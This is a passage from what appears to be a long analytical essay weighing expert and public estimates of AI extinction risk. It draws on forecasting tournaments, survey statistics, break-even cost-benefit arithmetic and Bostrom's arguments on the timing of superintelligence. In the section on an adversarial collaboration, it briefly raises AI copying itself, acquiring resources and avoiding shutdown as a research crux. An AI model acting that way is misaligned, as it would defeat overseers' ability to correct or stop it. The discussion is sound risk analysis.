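| AI kills more than 10% of humanity within five years | 2.13% | 12% |
| AI reduces humanity to fewer than 5,000 people | 0.38% | 3% |

The specialists' estimate of the probability of extinction from AI was about eight times the superforecasters', even after months of argument. Secondhand reports can omit this difference. Saeri and colleagues write that forecasters in the tournament put the probability at roughly 3%, but that figure is the median for the specialists alone.

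LEAP's experts now put the chance of a catastrophe of the same size at 2% to 10%. That is lower than the AI specialists' estimate in 2022, even though AI has improved faster than most people in the tournament expected. LEAP draws on a wider range of professions, so the difference doesn't show that anyone became less worried. But the rise in public concern can't be justified just by saying that expert estimates have risen too.

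Wording affects non-specialists even more. When the Forecasting Research Institute asked members of the public about the risk of human extinction, one phrasing produced a median of 5% and another about 1 in 15 million. The institute's *Introducing LEAP* also originally misdescribed some answers as the probability of different speeds of AI progress, when the question had asked how the panel would later judge what had happened. The institute corrected the error after readers pointed it out.

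### Three verdicts from one set of answers

Suppose ten researchers give these probabilities that AI will cause human extinction: 0%, 0%, 1%, 2%, 5%, 5%, 10%, 20%, 40% and 80%. Their median is 5%, their mean is 16.3%, and 40% of them give a chance of at least 10%. These summary figures are almost the same as those in the 2023 survey. We can compare the ten answers with those of three imaginary publics.

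| Group | Median | Mean | Share giving at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| The ten researchers | 5% | 16.3% | 40% |
| A public where everyone says 5% | 5% | 5% | 0% |
| A public where everyone says 16% | 16% | 16% | 100% |
| A public where four in ten say 10% and the rest say 0% | 0% | 4% | 40% |

Each public matches the researchers on one measure but not on the other two. The public where everyone agrees with Ruth, the bookkeeper, looks well calibrated by the median but far too calm by the mean. The public where everyone says 16% matches the mean, but its estimate is three times the typical researcher's. The third public matches the share of researchers who put the risk at 10% or above, although most of its members see no danger.

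A Common Dreams article used the mean, attributing a "one-in-six chance of doom" to the average researcher. That wording suggests that a typical researcher believes this, but seven of the ten researchers in the example give a number below the mean. Removing the 80% estimate would cut the mean to 9.2% and leave the median at 5%.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) used the share instead. As part of its evidence for a broad consensus that the threat is significant, it cited the 38% of researchers who gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome. The other 62% gave less than 10%. Small changes in the cut-off can also change the share. In the example, 40% of researchers say "at least 10%" but only 30% say "more than 10%".

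Which of the three summaries to use depends on the purpose. The median describes a typical researcher's view. The mean makes more sense for calculating expected harm if each researcher is equally likely to be right, because the 80% answer should then get a tenth of the weight instead of disappearing. The share shows how many researchers take the danger seriously, but not how large they think it is. Anyone who claims the public is more or less worried than the experts should state which summary they used and ideally show the whole spread.

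### How forecasters can be scored

Experts' estimates are useful as a yardstick only if they contain information about the risk. One way to test this is to score the same experts' forecasts on questions that have since been settled. The Brier score, a common measure, squares the gap between the forecast and the outcome (1 if the event occurred, 0 if it did not), so lower scores are better. Someone who gave 25% to an event that then happened scores 0.56, and one who gave it 2% scores 0.96.

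By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* found that both groups had badly underestimated AI progress, and that superforecasters had underestimated it more. The table shows the probability each group had given to the result AI achieved.

| What AI achieved | Superforecasters | Specialists |
|---|---|---|
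| Score on MATH (competition mathematics problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The specialists look better here, but the two groups were about equally accurate across all the settled questions, which also covered climate technology and weapons. Both were too optimistic about green technology. Specialists expected the world to capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide directly from the air in 2024, and superforecasters expected 0.32 million, but the true figure was 0.01 million. So the superforecasters did not underestimate technology in general.

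The results give some support for using expert panels. Participants were much more accurate than a sample of educated members of the public. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts also improved accuracy considerably, which is a reason to trust a panel's median over any one famous person's estimate. But individual participants did no better than two simple rules, predicting no change and extending the current trend.

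More recent forecasts of AI progress have been more accurate. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that participants in a similar exercise for 2025 were about right on benchmarks, but underestimated the growth in AI companies' revenue and overestimated how much AI would matter to the public. LEAP's experts may still be too cautious. In spring 2026, their median forecast was that by the end of the year the best AI would succeed 80% of the time at software tasks that take a human expert 3.4 hours. A model had already reached 3.1 hours on 8 May.

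The institute found almost no link between forecasters' accuracy on the settled questions and their beliefs about long-term risk. The most accurate forecasters were not consistently more or less worried than the others. The 2025 results therefore don't establish whether the superforecasters' 0.38% or the specialists' 3% is the better estimate of extinction risk.

The missed forecasts still matter indirectly, because LEAP's experts think a catastrophe this century is five times as likely if AI progresses rapidly. Someone who accepts that reasoning and learns that progress is faster than they assumed should raise their estimate of the risk. How much depends on things no benchmark measures, such as whether AI systems will pursue harmful goals and whether people could stop them.

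Waiting for the outcome wouldn't help much either. If humanity survives to 2100, a forecaster who put the risk of extinction at 0.38% will have given survival a 99.62% chance, and one who put it at 3% will have given it a 97% chance. The evidence would favour the first forecaster by a ratio of only 1.03 to 1. Forecasters can be tested on extinction only through their predictions about the steps that would lead to it.

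### What sceptics and worried experts could not settle

If experts disagree because they haven't heard each other's best arguments, a long discussion should bring them closer. Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* describes such a discussion among 22 people who disagreed sharply about the chance of AI causing an existential catastrophe by 2100. The concerned group, all specialists, put the chance at 20%, while the sceptics, mostly superforecasters, put it at 0.12%. The definition of existential catastrophe included extinction and a collapse from which humanity would not recover, such as a population below one million for at least a million years.

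The participants looked for cruxes, meaning questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds. One of the best was whether independent evaluators would find that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Answering it was expected to close only about one percentage point of the 20-point gap, and neither side moved much towards the other during the project.

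The two groups agreed more about the distant future. Over the next thousand years, the sceptics gave a 30% chance that AI would do severe harm to humanity, such as a large fall in population or very low well-being, and the concerned group gave 40%. Much of the dispute was therefore about how soon such harm could come and whether it would be an existential catastrophe.

The remaining disagreement came from different starting assumptions. The sceptics expected the world to keep changing slowly, as it usually has, and wanted strong evidence before accepting a prediction of doom. The concerned group thought creating something more capable than humans was dangerous unless someone could show otherwise. Koçak and colleagues noted the same pattern among their podcast guests, whose disputes about extinction were also rarely moral. Evidence could therefore help in principle, but little of what these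 participants wanted was likely to arrive by 2030.

### Objections to relying on the experts

A common objection to surveys about AI risk is that worried people are more likely to take part. Only 17% of the researchers invited to the 2022 round of the AI Impacts survey replied. In the tournament, 42% of the specialists had attended meetings of effective altruists, a movement that treats AI risk as a priority, compared with 9% of superforecasters. Selection can have a large effect. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) surveyed 89 people at a Harvard talk on the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Before the talk, their median estimate was about 50%, ten times that of the AI researchers, though the question also asked them to assume that nobody interfered with AI companies.

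But selection can also push estimates down. As Kestin and Soares point out, people who choose a career in AI may be those who think its dangers are manageable, while people who expect a disaster may stay out of the field. The 2023 survey reached almost four times as many researchers as the previous one and added four publication venues, and the new groups held similar views to the old ones. This is some evidence that the result did not come from one unusual part of the field, but it doesn't show what people who ignored the survey think.

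Working for an AI company may also bias an expert's estimate. Staff may exaggerate the risk because it makes their product sound powerful, or because strict rules would keep out smaller competitors. In a Council on Foreign Relations survey of 350 experts (CFR, 2026), respondents named regulatory capture, in which companies gain power over the governments meant to oversee them, as one of their top concerns. Staff may also understate the risk to protect their salaries. It is therefore hard to know whether to adjust an estimate such as Evan Hubinger's, of more than 10%, up or down.

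One response is to look at what employees ask for. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), published in July, many of them requested tools for pacing development. These tools could cost their employers a great deal, so the request is not obviously a sales pitch. A better check is to ask people with nothing to gain, such as the superforecasters. They gave much lower estimates of the risk of extinction than the specialists did, but they did not dismiss it. They also thought it more likely than LEAP's experts did that AI would cause a smaller disaster by 2050.

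Even independent people can share a culture. In a discussion of the *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk*, a commenter described an echo chamber in which organisers invite people partly because they already agree, give them memos by central figures, poll them, and then present the result as what leaders in the field believe. Agreement produced this way adds little evidence, because people who repeat the same argument don't add new reasons to believe it.

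Kauk put the AI Impacts question to 241 language models. Their median answer was 10%, and 90% of their answers fell between 3.5% and 15.8%. The models agreed far more closely than the human researchers did, but that is no reason to trust them more, because they had learned from much of the same text, probably including published expert surveys. Of the explanations they gave, 18% mentioned surveys, experts or forecasters.

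AI researchers do not all belong to one culture, however. *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026) reports that academics at a 2017 meeting disliked speculation about advanced AI. Their field had earned a bad reputation by promising too much before the "AI winters", periods when progress disappointed and interest collapsed, and researchers had learned to stress rigorous results over predictions. That habit would tend to produce low estimates. Opposite biases don't necessarily cancel out, but because both exist, pointing to one of them can't show that experts as a whole are too worried.

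Forecasters also lack a base rate, which is how often similar events have happened before. An insurer can estimate the chance of a house fire because many houses have burned down, but AI has never caused a human extinction. That record is weak support for some critics' view that any estimate should start near zero. People can only ever count zero extinctions of their own species, however dangerous the past was, and AI did not exist for most of that past. Forecasters can use rates for parts of the problem, such as how often companies release unsafe products or states break agreements. They then have to judge how those parts fit together, and this is where the experts disagree.

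In their 2024 essay *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that a forecaster can justify a probability from past cases, a well-tested theory or personal judgment. Extinction from AI, they wrote, has no suitable past cases and no such theory, so only judgment remains, and nobody can measure how good people's judgment is about events this rare. They concluded that governments should not base policy on such probabilities and should prefer measures that make sense across a wide range of possible risks.

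Their criticism is strongest against precise figures, since nothing in the tournament or the surveys could justify treating a 5% risk differently from a 3% risk. But governments still need a probability even if they decline to state one, because a government that decides to do nothing about extinction is acting as if the risk were small or beyond its control. And if the estimates are too unreliable to show that the public should be worried, they also can't show that it is worrying too much.

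Even a wide range of expert estimates can show that some views are extreme. The sceptics in the adversarial collaboration said 0.12% and the concerned group said 20%, and the medians of all the other expert groups fall between them. Ruth's 5% is well inside that range. Anyone who says the risk is zero is outside it, and so are the 27% of American voters who called extinction from AI likely, if they meant more than an even chance. People outside the range might still be right, as a few well-known experts put the risk above 80%, but they can't claim that most experts agree with them.

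## Weighing expected loss against the cost of acting

Expert estimates range from 0.12% to 20%, which is too wide a range to settle how worried people should be. Economists avoid part of this problem by judging particular responses instead of levels of worry. A safety rule, a research programme or a pause in development is worthwhile if the harm it is expected to prevent is greater than its cost. Some responses are worthwhile even at the lowest estimate, while others may not be even near the highest.

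### The break-even probability

A response passes the test when:

**probability of the harm × loss if it happens × share of the risk removed > cost of the response**

Suppose a town has a 1% chance each year of a flood that would do $50 million of damage, and a wall would remove 80% of that risk. The wall prevents $400,000 of expected damage a year, so it is worth having if it costs less than that per year.

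If nobody knows the chance of a flood, the town can rearrange the formula:

**break-even probability = cost ÷ (loss × share of the risk removed)**

A wall costing $200,000 a year breaks even if the yearly chance of a flood is 0.5%. The town then only needs to know whether the chance is above or below that, which is often much easier than estimating the chance itself.

Mueller and Stewart (2011), in *Balancing the Risks, Benefits, and Costs of Homeland Security*, applied this method to the extra $75 billion a year that the United States was spending on domestic security after the attacks of 11 September 2001. They assumed that the spending removed 45% of the risk. A car bomb in Times Square might do $100 million of damage. The spending would then pay for itself only if at least 1,667 such attacks a year, or more than four a day, would happen without it ($75 billion ÷ ($100 million × 0.45)).

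*Evaluating Counterterrorism Spending* (Mueller and Stewart, 2014) assumed a 50% reduction in risk, and its break-even point depended heavily on the size of the attack.

| Type of attack | Loss | Break-even frequency |
|---|---|---|
| Boston Marathon bombing | $500 million | 300 a year |
| London bombings of 2005 | $5 billion | 30 a year |
| 11 September 2001 | $200 billion | 3 every four years |
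| Nuclear bomb at Grand Central Station | $5 trillion | 1 every 33 years |

Islamist terrorists killed 19 people in the United States in the twelve years after 2001, so Mueller and Stewart concluded that the increase in counterterrorism spending was probably too large. They found the FBI's $3 billion counterterrorism budget easier to justify. If it removed 90% of the risk, it would pay for itself by stopping one attack on the scale of 11 September every 60 years.

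Someone who expects a nuclear attack every few decades could use the last row of the table to defend the whole $75 billion. Mueller and Stewart reply that this person should pay for measures against nuclear terrorism, since most of the money was spent on other things. Similarly, fear of extinction from AI can justify only those AI rules that make extinction less likely.

Analysts can check a break-even probability for terrorism against insurance prices and a long record of attacks. In 2009, the typical premium for insuring a $303 million property against terrorism was $9,541, which implies that insurers put the yearly chance of an attack on it below 1 in 30,000. Nobody sells insurance against human extinction, so a break-even probability for AI has to be compared with expert judgment.

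### What removing a small risk of death is worth

To apply the formula to deaths, economists need to express them in money. They look at what people pay for smoke alarms and bicycle helmets, or how much extra workers earn in dangerous jobs. If 10,000 workers each get an extra $1,000 for accepting an additional 1 in 10,000 chance of dying, together they receive $10 million for one expected death. That sum is called the value of a statistical life, because it is based on small risks across many people rather than the worth of a particular person's life. The US Department of Transportation used $11.8 million for 2021, with a range of about $7 million to $16.5 million.

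At $10 million per statistical life:

- Removing a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 a person.
- Removing a 0.1% risk is worth $10,000 a person.
- Removing only a tenth of that 0.1% risk is worth $1,000 a person.

The answer has fallen a hundredfold, though the value of life has not changed. A safety measure that cuts a 0.1% risk by a tenth is worth $500 a person but not $2,000.

The formula multiplies its inputs, so a tenfold error in any of them makes the result wrong by a factor of ten. The conclusion therefore depends most on the inputs people know least about.

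| Input | Low | High | High ÷ low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value of a statistical life | $7 million | $16.5 million | 2.4 |
| Chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 | 0.12% | 20% | 167 |
| Share of the risk a measure removes | Nothing | Nearly all | No limit |

The estimated benefit of acting can roughly double or halve depending on the value assigned to a life, but it can change more than a hundredfold depending on the probability assigned to the harm. It also depends on whether the measure works, because an ineffective measure has no benefit however likely the harm is.

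The larger sums are also less reliable. Agencies estimate the value of a statistical life from risks of around 1 in 10,000, and people may not pay a hundred times as much to remove a risk a hundred times as large. Many couldn't afford $100,000, which is more than annual US GDP per person.

Ruth's 5% chance of extinction this century is about 0.5% a decade if the risk is spread evenly. By this arithmetic, a programme that cut the risk by a tenth would be worth $5,000 to her over ten years. She spends nothing, which is consistent with her estimate because her $5,000 would have almost no effect on the risk unless millions of other people also paid. Her support for strict rules is better evidence than her spending of how much she values reducing the danger.

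### Whether prevention passes the test

In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley applied the test to a package of measures against nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI disasters. They defined a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least five billion people. Using published risk estimates, they put the average American's chance of dying in such a catastrophe within a decade at about 1%, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

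They expected the package to cost less than $400 billion over the decade and to cut the chance of a catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points. Their cautious calculation has three steps:

1. An American would have at least a 5 in 9 chance of dying in such a catastrophe. Across 330 million people, a cut of 0.1 points therefore saves at least 181,500 American lives in expectation.
2. At $7 million each, these lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
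3. The benefit might arrive only after ten years. Discounting it at 7% a year leaves $646 billion.

The package passes the cost-benefit test, but without much room for error. It would break even if it cut the risk by about 0.06 percentage points, and the assumed cut of 0.1 points is a judgment. Shulman and Thornley defend that figure by imagining many worlds that fit what we know about ours and claiming that the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand of them. They think 0.5 points is a better estimate. With that figure, a life valued at $11.8 million and a discount rate of 3%, the benefits are more than 20 times the cost.

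Most of the money in the package goes to stopping pandemics, and only a small part, at most $10 billion, goes to AI safety research and governance. On the authors' cautious assumptions, $10 billion breaks even if it cuts the chance of a catastrophe by about 1 in 65,000. The sceptics' estimate of 0.12% by 2100 is roughly 1 in 6,400 per decade, so the money would have to remove about a tenth of the risk. On the authors' much higher estimate for AI, it would have to remove less than one part in 600. Spending on this scale is therefore worth its cost on almost any expert's estimate, provided that it achieves something.

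### How much to spend

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) models a typical person who divides income between consumption and safety. After some years, either AI kills everyone or the danger passes for good. Each extra dollar spent on safety makes survival a little more likely but leaves less to live on, so the person should stop spending on safety when the next dollar would do more good as consumption.

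His baseline assumes a 1% risk of extinction in ten years, of which half is beyond anyone's power to remove. Spending a whole year's GDP would remove half of the rest:

**remaining risk = 0.5% + 0.5% × (½)^(years of GDP spent)**

He values a life at $10 million, about 180 times what an average American consumes in a year, and gives no weight to future generations. The table shows annual spending in the model when one assumption changes.

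| Assumption | Share of GDP |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 15.8% |
| Risk of 2% | 23.2% |
| Risk of 0.5% | 8.3% |
| Risk of 0.1% | 0% |
| Only a fifth of the risk is removable | 5.9% |
| A year's GDP removes only a fifth of the removable risk | 7.2% |
| Life valued at $5 million | 8.3% |

Jones then ran ten million simulations, varying the risk from 0% to 2% along with the other uncertain inputs. Optimal spending on reducing the risk averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% in about two-thirds of the runs. In a third it was zero, mostly because the risk was low or spending did little to reduce it.

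These percentages come from the March 2025 draft and are hard to reconcile with its inputs. American consumption was about $56,000 a person each year, so spending 15.8% of it for ten years would cost about $88,000. That would lower the risk from 1% to 0.67%, a reduction worth about $33,000 at $10 million per life. The discrepancy seems to arise because the model's benefit reflects ten years of safety spending, but its cost includes only one year of lost consumption. If the cost included all ten years, the baseline answer would be zero.

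Safety spending can still be worthwhile, because the baseline underestimates how much the first dollars would achieve. It implies that spending 1% of GDP, around $280 billion, would remove only about 0.7% of the removable risk. Shulman and Thornley expect the first few billion to achieve far more than later billions, since governments have left many of the cheapest measures unfunded. The case for spending billions is therefore much stronger than the case for spending several per cent of GDP.

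Jones also compares AI with Covid-19, when Americans gave up nearly 4% of GDP in response to a mortality risk of about 0.3%. He suggests that an AI risk at least as large could deserve a similar effort. At $10 million per life, removing a 0.3% risk would be worth $30,000 per person, and 4% of GDP is about $3,400 per person, so the Covid response was worth its cost if it removed at least 11% of the risk. But people knew that staying at home would reduce infections, whereas nobody has measured how much a dollar of AI safety research reduces the risk of extinction. Jones also accepts that there is little reason to think 4% was the right amount for Covid.

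### When a small probability can be ignored

Price's rule is that the worse an outcome would be, the less probable it must be before anyone may ignore it. This follows from the break-even formula, because a loss ten times larger makes the break-even probability ten times smaller if nothing else changes. He adds that a person who wants to dismiss the danger has to show that it is extremely unlikely, while a person raising the alarm only has to show that it isn't.

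Price's rule leaves out the cost of acting and the share of the risk that action would remove. His upper limit for an acceptable risk is one in ten million. If a life is valued at $10 million, removing a risk of that size is worth $1 per person, or about $330 million for the whole United States. That would pay for a serious research programme but not for slowing down an industry. His limit is therefore a good test of whether a danger deserves investigation, but expensive measures need a higher threshold.

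The remaining objection is Pascal's mugging, which holds that a large enough imagined loss could justify any precaution. Mueller and Stewart quote the security analyst Bruce Schneier as saying that worst-case thinking can support any position or its opposite. In his example, a nuclear power plant could melt down, but without one the country could run short of power and collapse.

One reply is to count only the loss of people alive today. At $10 million each, the lives of all 330 million Americans come to $3.3 quadrillion. Removing a one-in-a-trillion chance of losing them would be worth only $3,300, while removing a 0.1% chance would be worth $3.3 trillion. Absurdly unlikely scenarios therefore stop mattering, but a 0.1% risk does not. The problem returns only if the loss has no upper limit, as it might if it included every future generation.

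### When people ignore probability altogether

The formula depends on the probability of harm, which people often neglect. Sunstein (2002), in *Probability Neglect*, argues that strong emotions make people focus on how bad an outcome would be and too little on how likely it is. In one experiment he describes, people said how much they would pay to avoid a chance of a $20 penalty or of a painful electric shock. The median payment to avoid the penalty rose from $1 at a 1% chance to $18 at a 99% chance. For the shock, it rose only from $7 to $10.

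Sunstein also asked 83 law students what they would pay to remove a cancer risk from arsenic in drinking water. Some considered a risk of 1 in 1,000,000 and others a risk of 1 in 100,000, so under standard theory the second group should pay about ten times as much.

| Description of the cancer | Mean payment at 1 in 1,000,000 | Mean payment at 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | $71 | $194 |
| Gruesome | $133 | $241 |

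Neither increase came close to tenfold. The payment rose by a smaller percentage when the description was gruesome, but the difference was not statistically significant, so this experiment is better evidence of neglect in general than of emotion making it worse. *Overreaction to Fearsome Risks* (Sunstein and Zeckhauser, 2011) makes the stronger claim that payments to avoid a vividly described arsenic risk didn't vary at all across a tenfold difference in risk. That matches the students' medians, which were $100 in both gruesome groups, but not their means.

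Officials can make the same mistake. Mueller and Stewart describe how the Department of Homeland Security often scored possible targets by giving up to 80 points for vulnerability and consequences and up to 20 for the likelihood of an attack. It added the two scores when it should have multiplied them, so a target that nobody would ever attack could still get 80 points out of 100.

Because extinction is frightening, probability neglect could well inflate concern about AI. But it can also reduce concern, since people often treat a small risk as zero. In one study that Sunstein cites, 90% of people said they wouldn't wear a seat belt after learning that the chance of dying on a single trip was 0.00000025. So a high level of concern doesn't by itself show neglect. Ruth is neglecting probability if she would demand the same strict rules at a risk of 0.005% as at 5%, but not if she would drop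 the demand at 0.005%, even if her 5% estimate is wrong.

### When nobody knows the probability

Uncertainty about a probability can strengthen the case for acting now instead of waiting for a better estimate. NASA's managers aimed for a shuttle failure rate of 1 in 100,000 launches, while the engineers estimated 1 in 100. Suppose a manager was 99% sure that the true rate was 1 in 100,000 but allowed a 1% chance that the engineers were right. The average of the two rates, weighted by that confidence, is about 1 in 9,000, so the 1% doubt makes the risk eleven times larger.

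Not every alarming estimate deserves much weight. The manager had good reason to take the engineers seriously because they knew the shuttle. Giving 1% weight to every frightening estimate would let anyone raise the average by making one up.

A range of estimates can be enough to reach a decision. Sunstein (2024), in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, gives the example of a rule that costs $100 million and has benefits between $150 million and $5 billion. Regulators should go ahead even if they can't say where in that range the benefits will fall.

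The same approach can narrow the dispute about AI. Suppose a measure would remove a tenth of the risk. That reduction is worth $1,200 a person if the risk is 0.12%, and $200,000 if it is 20%. A measure that costs $500 a person is worth its cost at either estimate, so sceptics and worried experts could both support it without settling their disagreement. They need to settle it only for measures that cost more than $1,200 a person. These figures overstate the benefit because they treat the whole risk by 2100 as a risk of death to people alive now, and they hold only if the measure works.

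Sunstein doubts that anyone can put a meaningful probability on horrific harm from AI in the next 50 years. Economists call this Knightian uncertainty, meaning that people can list the possible outcomes but have no basis for saying how likely each is. If he is right, the range of expert estimates doesn't really limit the risk, and the break-even method may not give an answer.

One alternative is the maximin rule, which means choosing the option whose worst possible outcome is least bad. An article in Lawfare argues that this caution suits AI, because regulation that removes a meaningful risk of catastrophe can be better than waiting until someone can measure the costs and benefits. The precautionary principle, a looser version of the same idea, recommends protecting against a serious possible harm even without proof that it will occur.

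In *The Paralyzing Principle*, Sunstein objects that there are risks on every side. Banning a technology can cause deaths that the technology would have prevented, so a principle that forbids every risky step also forbids doing nothing. In *Maximin* (2020), he calls the maximin rule "a terrible idea" for regulation in general, but he accepts it in some circumstances, such as when the worst cases are very bad and not improbable.

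Sunstein's 2024 paper discusses a defence of precaution by the philosopher Stephen Gardiner, who builds on John Rawls. Gardiner argues that maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad, makes sense if nobody can assign probabilities, the worst outcome is unacceptable but realistic, and people care little about what they would give up to avoid it. AI could meet the first two conditions. Whether it meets the third depends on the precaution. Testing the most powerful models before release might sacrifice very little, but Sunstein warns that eliminating AI's worst cases entirely would mean losing extraordinary gains in money, health and safety.

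### What a precaution gives up

In the formula, those lost gains count against acting. If a pause in AI development cut a 1% risk of death by a tenth but also delayed medical treatments that would have saved one person in a thousand, the two effects would cancel out. People for and against a pause can therefore both argue that lives are at stake.

Jones had studied this trade-off in 2024, asking what one-time risk of extinction people should accept in exchange for 10% economic growth a year. He found that they might accept quite a large one if AI also helped them live longer. *‘The AI Dilemma’*, which summarizes and extends that work for effective altruists, allows for growth without advanced AI and for a pause to work on safety. Both weaken the case for accepting a high risk, since people no longer have to choose between taking the risk now and losing the benefits for good.

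Delaying AI development usually only postpones its benefits, whereas extinction is permanent. But people who die during the delay never receive those benefits, so the length of a pause matters. Bostrom has modelled when to end one.

Most safety measures don't require a pause. Most Americans told Quinnipiac that they supported independent safety standards. If these cost each person $100 a year for ten years, they would break even by reducing a 0.1% risk by a tenth. The minority who wanted to stop developing powerful AI until its safety could be evaluated supported a measure that could cost far more. It might still be justified, but the risk would have to be higher or the pause would have to reduce it by more.

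### Whether to count future generations

Extinction would also prevent future people from being born. Jones's baseline rises from 15.8% of GDP to 29.5% when he counts as many future people as are alive today and values each of their lives at twice the remaining life of an average adult today. There could be many more future people than that, and longtermists, who give great weight to humanity's distant future, argue that losing them would be an overwhelming moral loss.

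Shulman and Thornley object that this argument would support cutting pensions and medical care for a tiny reduction in the risk of extinction, which voters would never accept. Many people also reject its premise because they don't believe that failing to create a happy person harms anyone.

The authors argue that governments can justify these measures without giving extra weight to future generations. About 80% of the years of American life their package would save belong to people already alive. They also expect the most effective measures against extinction to pass an ordinary cost-benefit test, so spending more for the sake of future generations would reduce the risk only a little further. For example, if safer research would halve a 1% risk from an engineered pathogen and early detection would then halve what remained, the first measure would cut the risk by 0.5 percentage points and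 the second by only 0.25.

Some measures would mainly help future generations, such as shelters where a few survivors could rebuild civilisation. Shulman and Thornley would let governments pay for these to the extent that citizens want them. If Americans were willing to give an average of $5 a year, that would raise $1.65 billion.

### The size of the risk or the good of more effort

AI safety spending can pass a cost-benefit test without being the best use of money. Shulman and Thornley's $400 billion package would cut the chance of five billion deaths by 0.1 percentage points, saving about five million lives in expectation at $80,000 each. Mueller and Stewart cite estimates that $2 billion spent on immunisation and nutrition could save 1.5 million lives, at about $1,300 each. Those estimates are from around 2011, and the cheapest opportunities may since have gone, but the gap is large.

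The comparison might differ for AI alone. If $10 billion of safety work cut the chance of a catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points, it would save the same five million lives at $2,000 each. If it cut the chance by only 0.001 points, each life would cost $200,000 to save. Both reductions are guesses, and the choice between them matters more than whether the total risk is 2% or 10%.

Worry and probability estimates should still follow the size of the risk. An asteroid is not less likely to hit the Earth just because nobody can deflect it. Policy demands and spending should follow the good that more effort would do. Spending on protection against a 5% risk of death would not be worthwhile if nothing could reduce that risk, whereas halving a 0.5% risk would be worth up to $25,000 a person.

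However, people rarely know in advance that nothing can be done. Someone has to take a danger seriously enough to look for a remedy before anyone can estimate what the remedy would achieve. Looking usually involves giving up less than a ban or a pause would, so a large risk can justify a search for solutions even when it doesn't yet justify adopting any of the available ones.

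## Whether concern can go too far

Concern about a danger can rise past the best level and do more harm than good. The best-known warning that this could happen with AI comes from Nick Bostrom, whose work did much to spread the fear that AI could destroy humanity. In a 2023 interview with Florence Read for the magazine UnHerd, he said that people should be slightly more worried than they were, but that he had begun to fear their worry would not stop at the right level.

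### Bostrom's argument

His argument has five premises:

1. **The best futures need advanced AI.** Bostrom thinks that every path to a really great future leads through superintelligence, so never building it would be a tragedy.
2. **Concern was slightly too low in 2023.** AI was more dangerous than most people had realised.
3. **Opinion moves in herds.** People might stampede into condemning AI, and a stampede doesn't stop at the best level.
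4. **Stigma could become permanent.** If nobody could say anything good about AI, governments might ban it for good. Bostrom called this outcome a "permafrost". He thought it unlikely, but less unlikely than a year before.
5. **Waiting isn't safe.** Another technology, such as synthetic biology, could destroy humanity before anyone builds the AI that might have protected it.

If the first premise is true, a permanent ban on AI would itself be an existential catastrophe, even if nobody died. Someone who thinks humanity could flourish for millennia without superintelligence will see the ban as a much smaller loss.

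The second premise may be out of date, although Pew's measure of public worry was no higher in June 2026 than in August 2023. The third premise also fits recent American opinion poorly. Fear of extinction has grown among liberals but not among conservatives, which looks more like a political divide than alarm spreading through the whole public.

### Which dangerous technology should come first

Bostrom told Read that he would like AI to arrive before any radical revolution in biotechnology. If humanity develops advanced synthetic biology first, then molecular nanotechnology (machines that build things from individual molecules), and AI last, it has to survive three separate dangers. If AI comes first and goes well, he expects it to deal with the other two dangers.

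If each of the three technologies had a 10% chance of causing extinction, humanity would have a 73% chance of surviving them all (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9). With AI first, the chance would be 90%. Even if arriving early made AI twice as dangerous, the chance would be 80%, so AI first would still be the safer order.

This arithmetic leaves out other ways people might reduce the risks that AI would remove. If vaccines, treaties and checks on DNA orders halved the risks from biotechnology and nanotechnology, the chance of surviving would be 81% when developing AI last. Developing AI first would then be slightly more dangerous if haste doubled the risk from AI. Bostrom has since acknowledged that systems just short of superintelligence could spread the ability to make new biological weapons. In that case, hurrying towards AI would bring the biotechnology danger forward too.

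### How long to wait for safer AI

In the interview, Bostrom was mostly concerned with humanity's long-term future. Three years later, in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026), he considered only people already alive and asked when launching superintelligence would give them the most years of life. He compared humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who might die in surgery but would soon die without it.

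His simplest model assumes that people have 40 years left on average. If superintelligence cured ageing and gave everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, they would have about 1,400. Launching it immediately is then better than never launching it if:

**(1 − risk of extinction) × 1,400 > 40**

This is true for any risk below about 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33%.

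In the next model, people can wait while researchers make AI safer. Each year of waiting removes a fixed share of the remaining risk, but some people die before they can benefit. The table shows the best delay for several starting levels of risk.

| Share of the risk removed each year | 5% risk | 20% risk | 50% risk | 80% risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | No delay | No delay | No delay | No delay |
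| 1% | No delay | No delay | No delay | 14.3 years |
| 10% | No delay | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |

In the model, waiting is worthwhile until another year of safety work would save only about as many people as would die of ordinary causes that year. If researchers remove 10% of the risk each year, the best choice is to launch when the chance of killing everyone is still about 19%.

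A more detailed version assumes that safety research speeds up once researchers have the finished system to test. The best plan is then often to develop superintelligence quickly but pause, usually for months or a few years, before releasing it. Bostrom summarizes this as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He adds that people who are old, ill or poor have more to gain from an early launch and less to lose, so giving their interests extra weight would shorten the pause.

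These results depend on assumptions that a reader could reasonably reject:

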